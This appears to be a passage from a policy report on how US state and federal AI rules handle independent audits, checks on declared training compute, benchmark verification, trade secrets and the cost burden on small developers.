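Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of SB 315 as signed on 6 July 2026. The law covers every developer of a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue need an audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

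The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, gives more detail on what auditors do. The audit covers compliance with the whole section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. That section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor has grounds to check the safety figures in a report, though nothing requires the auditor to recalculate them. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict notes and copies. Recounting a benchmark score from thousands of log files under those conditions would be difficult unless the developer also let the auditor run software there.

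Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to collect results from many developers, but the text doesn't specify which fields a summary must include, so one could still omit the number of attempts, the harness and the budget. Requiring a short list of fields would improve comparability more than requiring a machine-readable format.

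The maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of revenue, while the European maximum would be at least 3%. For the largest companies, the Illinois fine would matter much less than the publicity.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and a companion law, SB 813, on 9 September 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the first as Chapter 178 of that year's statutes. AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argues in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the public cannot expect industry to "grade its own homework". Despite the CBS headline, neither law requires developers to be audited, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For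 Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. However, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm.

Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to register from 1 January 2029. Registered auditors cannot evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved verification organisations. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

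These rules cover who may audit and how independent auditors must be, but not how to count training compute or score a benchmark. Two registered auditors could therefore approve figures that use different definitions.

The White House accord of 29 September is weaker still, as it is voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An audit of internal controls can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without showing whether its scores are comparable with other companies'.

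Congress could still change these rules. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November one of them, Lori Trahan, outlined a version under which more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. At the start of December, the bill was not law and Trahan had not released its full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state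 law is "more protective". For example, it would be hard to judge whether a yearly audit in Illinois is more protective than a precise definition in federal law.

### Checking declared compute

The Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues discusses three ways to verify a declared total. Regulators can compare the hardware-based and model-based estimates, protect whistleblowers, and monitor large computing clusters.

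A hypothetical example shows what the comparison can catch. A developer trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 1.44 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. To stay below the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, it declares only 8 trillion tokens, which would take 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A regulator learns from a cloud company that the developer used 10,000 H100s for six weeks. At their dense 16-bit peak, those chips could have performed 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

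| Tokens | Model-based total | Utilisation this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 trillion (true) | 1.44 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 40% |
| 8 trillion (declared) | 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 27% |
| 5 trillion | 6.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 17% |

The false declaration implies a utilisation of 27%, which passes because it is within the usual range of 20% to 60%. The developer would have to understate its tokens by more than half before the implied utilisation fell below 20%. The comparison therefore helps catch gross errors but is unlikely to catch a modest lie near a threshold.

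A regulator could narrow the range by having the developer repeat a few minutes of training on the same chips. If the chips reach 40% utilisation, they would process about 12 trillion tokens in six weeks, and the developer would have to account for reporting 4 trillion fewer. Long interruptions or failed runs might explain the gap, but those also leave records. The estimate from chip time and the estimate from $6PD$ would also have to cover the same work, since chips that generated synthetic data or served customers were busy without adding to $6PD$.

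Whistleblowers could reveal information missing from the records. Illinois's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster knows best how many chip-hours were used, but may not qualify. Extending protection to anyone who reports a false compute declaration would add very little burden.

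Monitoring clusters is the main way to detect undeclared training runs. A cluster of 10,000 H100s with ordinary supporting equipment and efficient cooling could draw about 13 megawatts, which an electricity meter would easily register. But nobody can tell from a meter reading whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, and a developer could split a run between several sites. Cloud companies' records of who used which chips are more informative, but when a developer owns the cluster, no outsider holds such records unless the law requires it.

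Erben and colleagues also propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to a training run, before it starts. This seems to be the part of their proposal that would help verification most, because a regulator who knows about a run in advance can specify which logs to keep. They add that the law needs to clarify how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold. Otherwise, a developer that reserves chips for a run of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and plans further training afterwards might claim that it doesn't yet know whether it will cross the threshold.

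### What an outside evaluator needs

Checking a benchmark score can mean recalculating it from the developer's own results, rerunning the same test, or giving the model new tasks. Each method requires different access and detects different problems.

| Check | Access needed | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Recount the results | Outcomes and logs for every task in every run, including discarded runs | Omitted tasks, counted cheating, choice of the best run |
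| Repeat the test | The same model version, tasks, grader, harness and budget | Unreported settings, faulty hosts, lucky results |
| Use new tasks | The model, and unpublished tasks of similar difficulty | Contamination, tuning to the test |

A recount takes little computing because it doesn't run the model again, and it would settle many of the disputes described earlier, but it relies on logs supplied by the developer. A repeat is better evidence, but the evaluator has to know that it is testing the model customers will get. At the time of the test, the developer can record a digital fingerprint of the model's files that would change if anyone altered a parameter. An inspector can later compare fingerprints with access to the developer's servers, but not by only sending requests over the internet.

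The evaluator also has to decide in advance how large a difference from the developer's score to accept. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, two single runs will differ by more than 5.5 points by chance about one time in twenty. If each side averages five runs, the corresponding limit is 2.5 points. Anyone should therefore do several runs before accusing a developer of exaggeration over a three-point gap.

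Repeating agent tests is expensive and takes time. Five repeats of GPT-6 Astra's maximum-effort run in the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3 would cost about $130,000, and Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra for deception. An evaluator needs access well before release, including access to any reasoning setting used for the published score, even if customers cannot buy it. The evaluator also needs a budget that does not depend on the findings and the right to publish an unwelcome result. For tests of dangerous abilities, the developer also has to switch off its classifiers or state that they were on.

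### Trade secrets

Companies have reason to worry that detailed disclosure would help their rivals, because the token count, data mixture and amount of reinforcement learning can reveal how a developer built its model. SB 53 and SB 315 both allow redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety, provided the developer describes and justifies each redaction and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

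Confidential filing addresses much of the objection that disclosure would reveal sensitive details. The developer gives the full calculation to a regulator or auditor, who publishes the total, states what it includes and confirms that the calculation matches that description. A total in FLOP reveals little about a model's design. If even the exact total is sensitive, the auditor could publish a range, such as 1 to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Readers could not repeat the calculation, but they would know whether two companies had counted the same things.

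The objection that disclosure helps rivals is much weaker for benchmark scores. A rival gains little from learning that a developer ran a test three times with a limit of 2 million tokens. Prompts and custom harnesses may have commercial value, but a developer can withhold those and still give a second score from a public harness. Redactions also need an outside check, because readers of a redacted report, such as METR's on Anthropic's research, cannot judge what the missing parts would have shown.

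### The burden on small developers

A fixed cost is hardest on the smallest companies. A $500,000 audit would equal 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 5% for one with $10 million. TPC benchmarks have always been expensive to run, and Shanley reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars on them.

The laws already address part of this objection. Illinois requires audits only for developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds. A frontier developer with less revenue has to publish only basic information about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The TPC likewise allows audit requirements to differ between classes of benchmark. Small AI developers could publish an automatically generated record from their testing software, label it unaudited, and pay for an audit only if they want to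 claim they beat a rival.

Differing state rules also make compliance harder for companies that operate in many states. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that differing definitions create uncertainty and that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. Reporting deadlines already differ, with developers generally having 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in Illinois. The two states' compute definitions so far match, because Illinois copied California's.

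Schruers's association has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate is almost no help in judging the cost of publishing a compute total or a list of test settings.

### Definitions that go out of date

AI methods change faster than legislation. A law written in 2023 that counted only initial training would now miss a growing share of the compute, and a standard harness from that year might not let an agent keep its earlier reasoning. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed the laws partly because national and international standards were still developing.

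Waiting for practice to settle leaves developers publishing figures that nobody can compare. It would be better to version the definitions, as the TPC does. When a TPC benchmark changes, a company can resubmit its result or upgrade it by an approved method. If it does neither, the old result moves to a historical list after six months. Companies may still cite it, but they have to name the version. An AI developer could similarly label its figures "compute, definition 2" and recalculate those for older models from its logs so that the series continues.

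Legislators could leave these definitions to a technical body that revises the details each year, and require every published figure to name the definition and version it uses. Erben and colleagues similarly propose regular reviews of compute thresholds. California's review sets a timetable, but changes still have to go through the Legislature, which is slow for a field where new training methods can spread within months. The technical body would also need members who don't work for the largest developers, since a small change in a definition can determine which developer ranks first.

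### Optimising to the standard

Once a test matters, companies will train and tune for it. The TPC and the crash-test organisations never found a permanent solution to this problem, and AI developers can adapt faster because they can generate training material that resembles the test.

A ban on benchmark specials would help with the most blatant cases. A harness written for particular ARC-AGI-3 games would fail the TPC's criterion because it has no use outside them. OpenAI's context features would pass, since any customer can use them for ordinary work. The criterion is harder to apply to training data. Practice problems may improve real mathematical ability as well as the score, and a developer can always argue that they were meant to improve ability.

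Private test sets are the strongest safeguard against training on test questions, but keeping them private is difficult. When an evaluator tests a closed model, the questions usually pass through the developer's servers, so the evaluator needs a binding promise that the developer will not store or study them. Funding can also compromise a private set, as with the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI owns. Outsiders also cannot check private questions for errors, which were common in FrontierMath.

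Repeated entries can inflate scores even if the questions stay secret. A developer that submits many versions of a model and publishes only the best score benefits from chance, just as it would by publishing the best of several runs. The organiser can prevent this by limiting the number of entries or publishing all of them.

The most durable arrangement is probably a public set of questions that anyone can inspect and a private set of similar difficulty that the evaluator replaces regularly. If a model scores 85% on the public questions and 70% on the private ones, readers have good reason to suspect tuning or contamination. This comparison requires the evaluator to confirm that the two sets are equally hard by testing models that cannot have seen either one.
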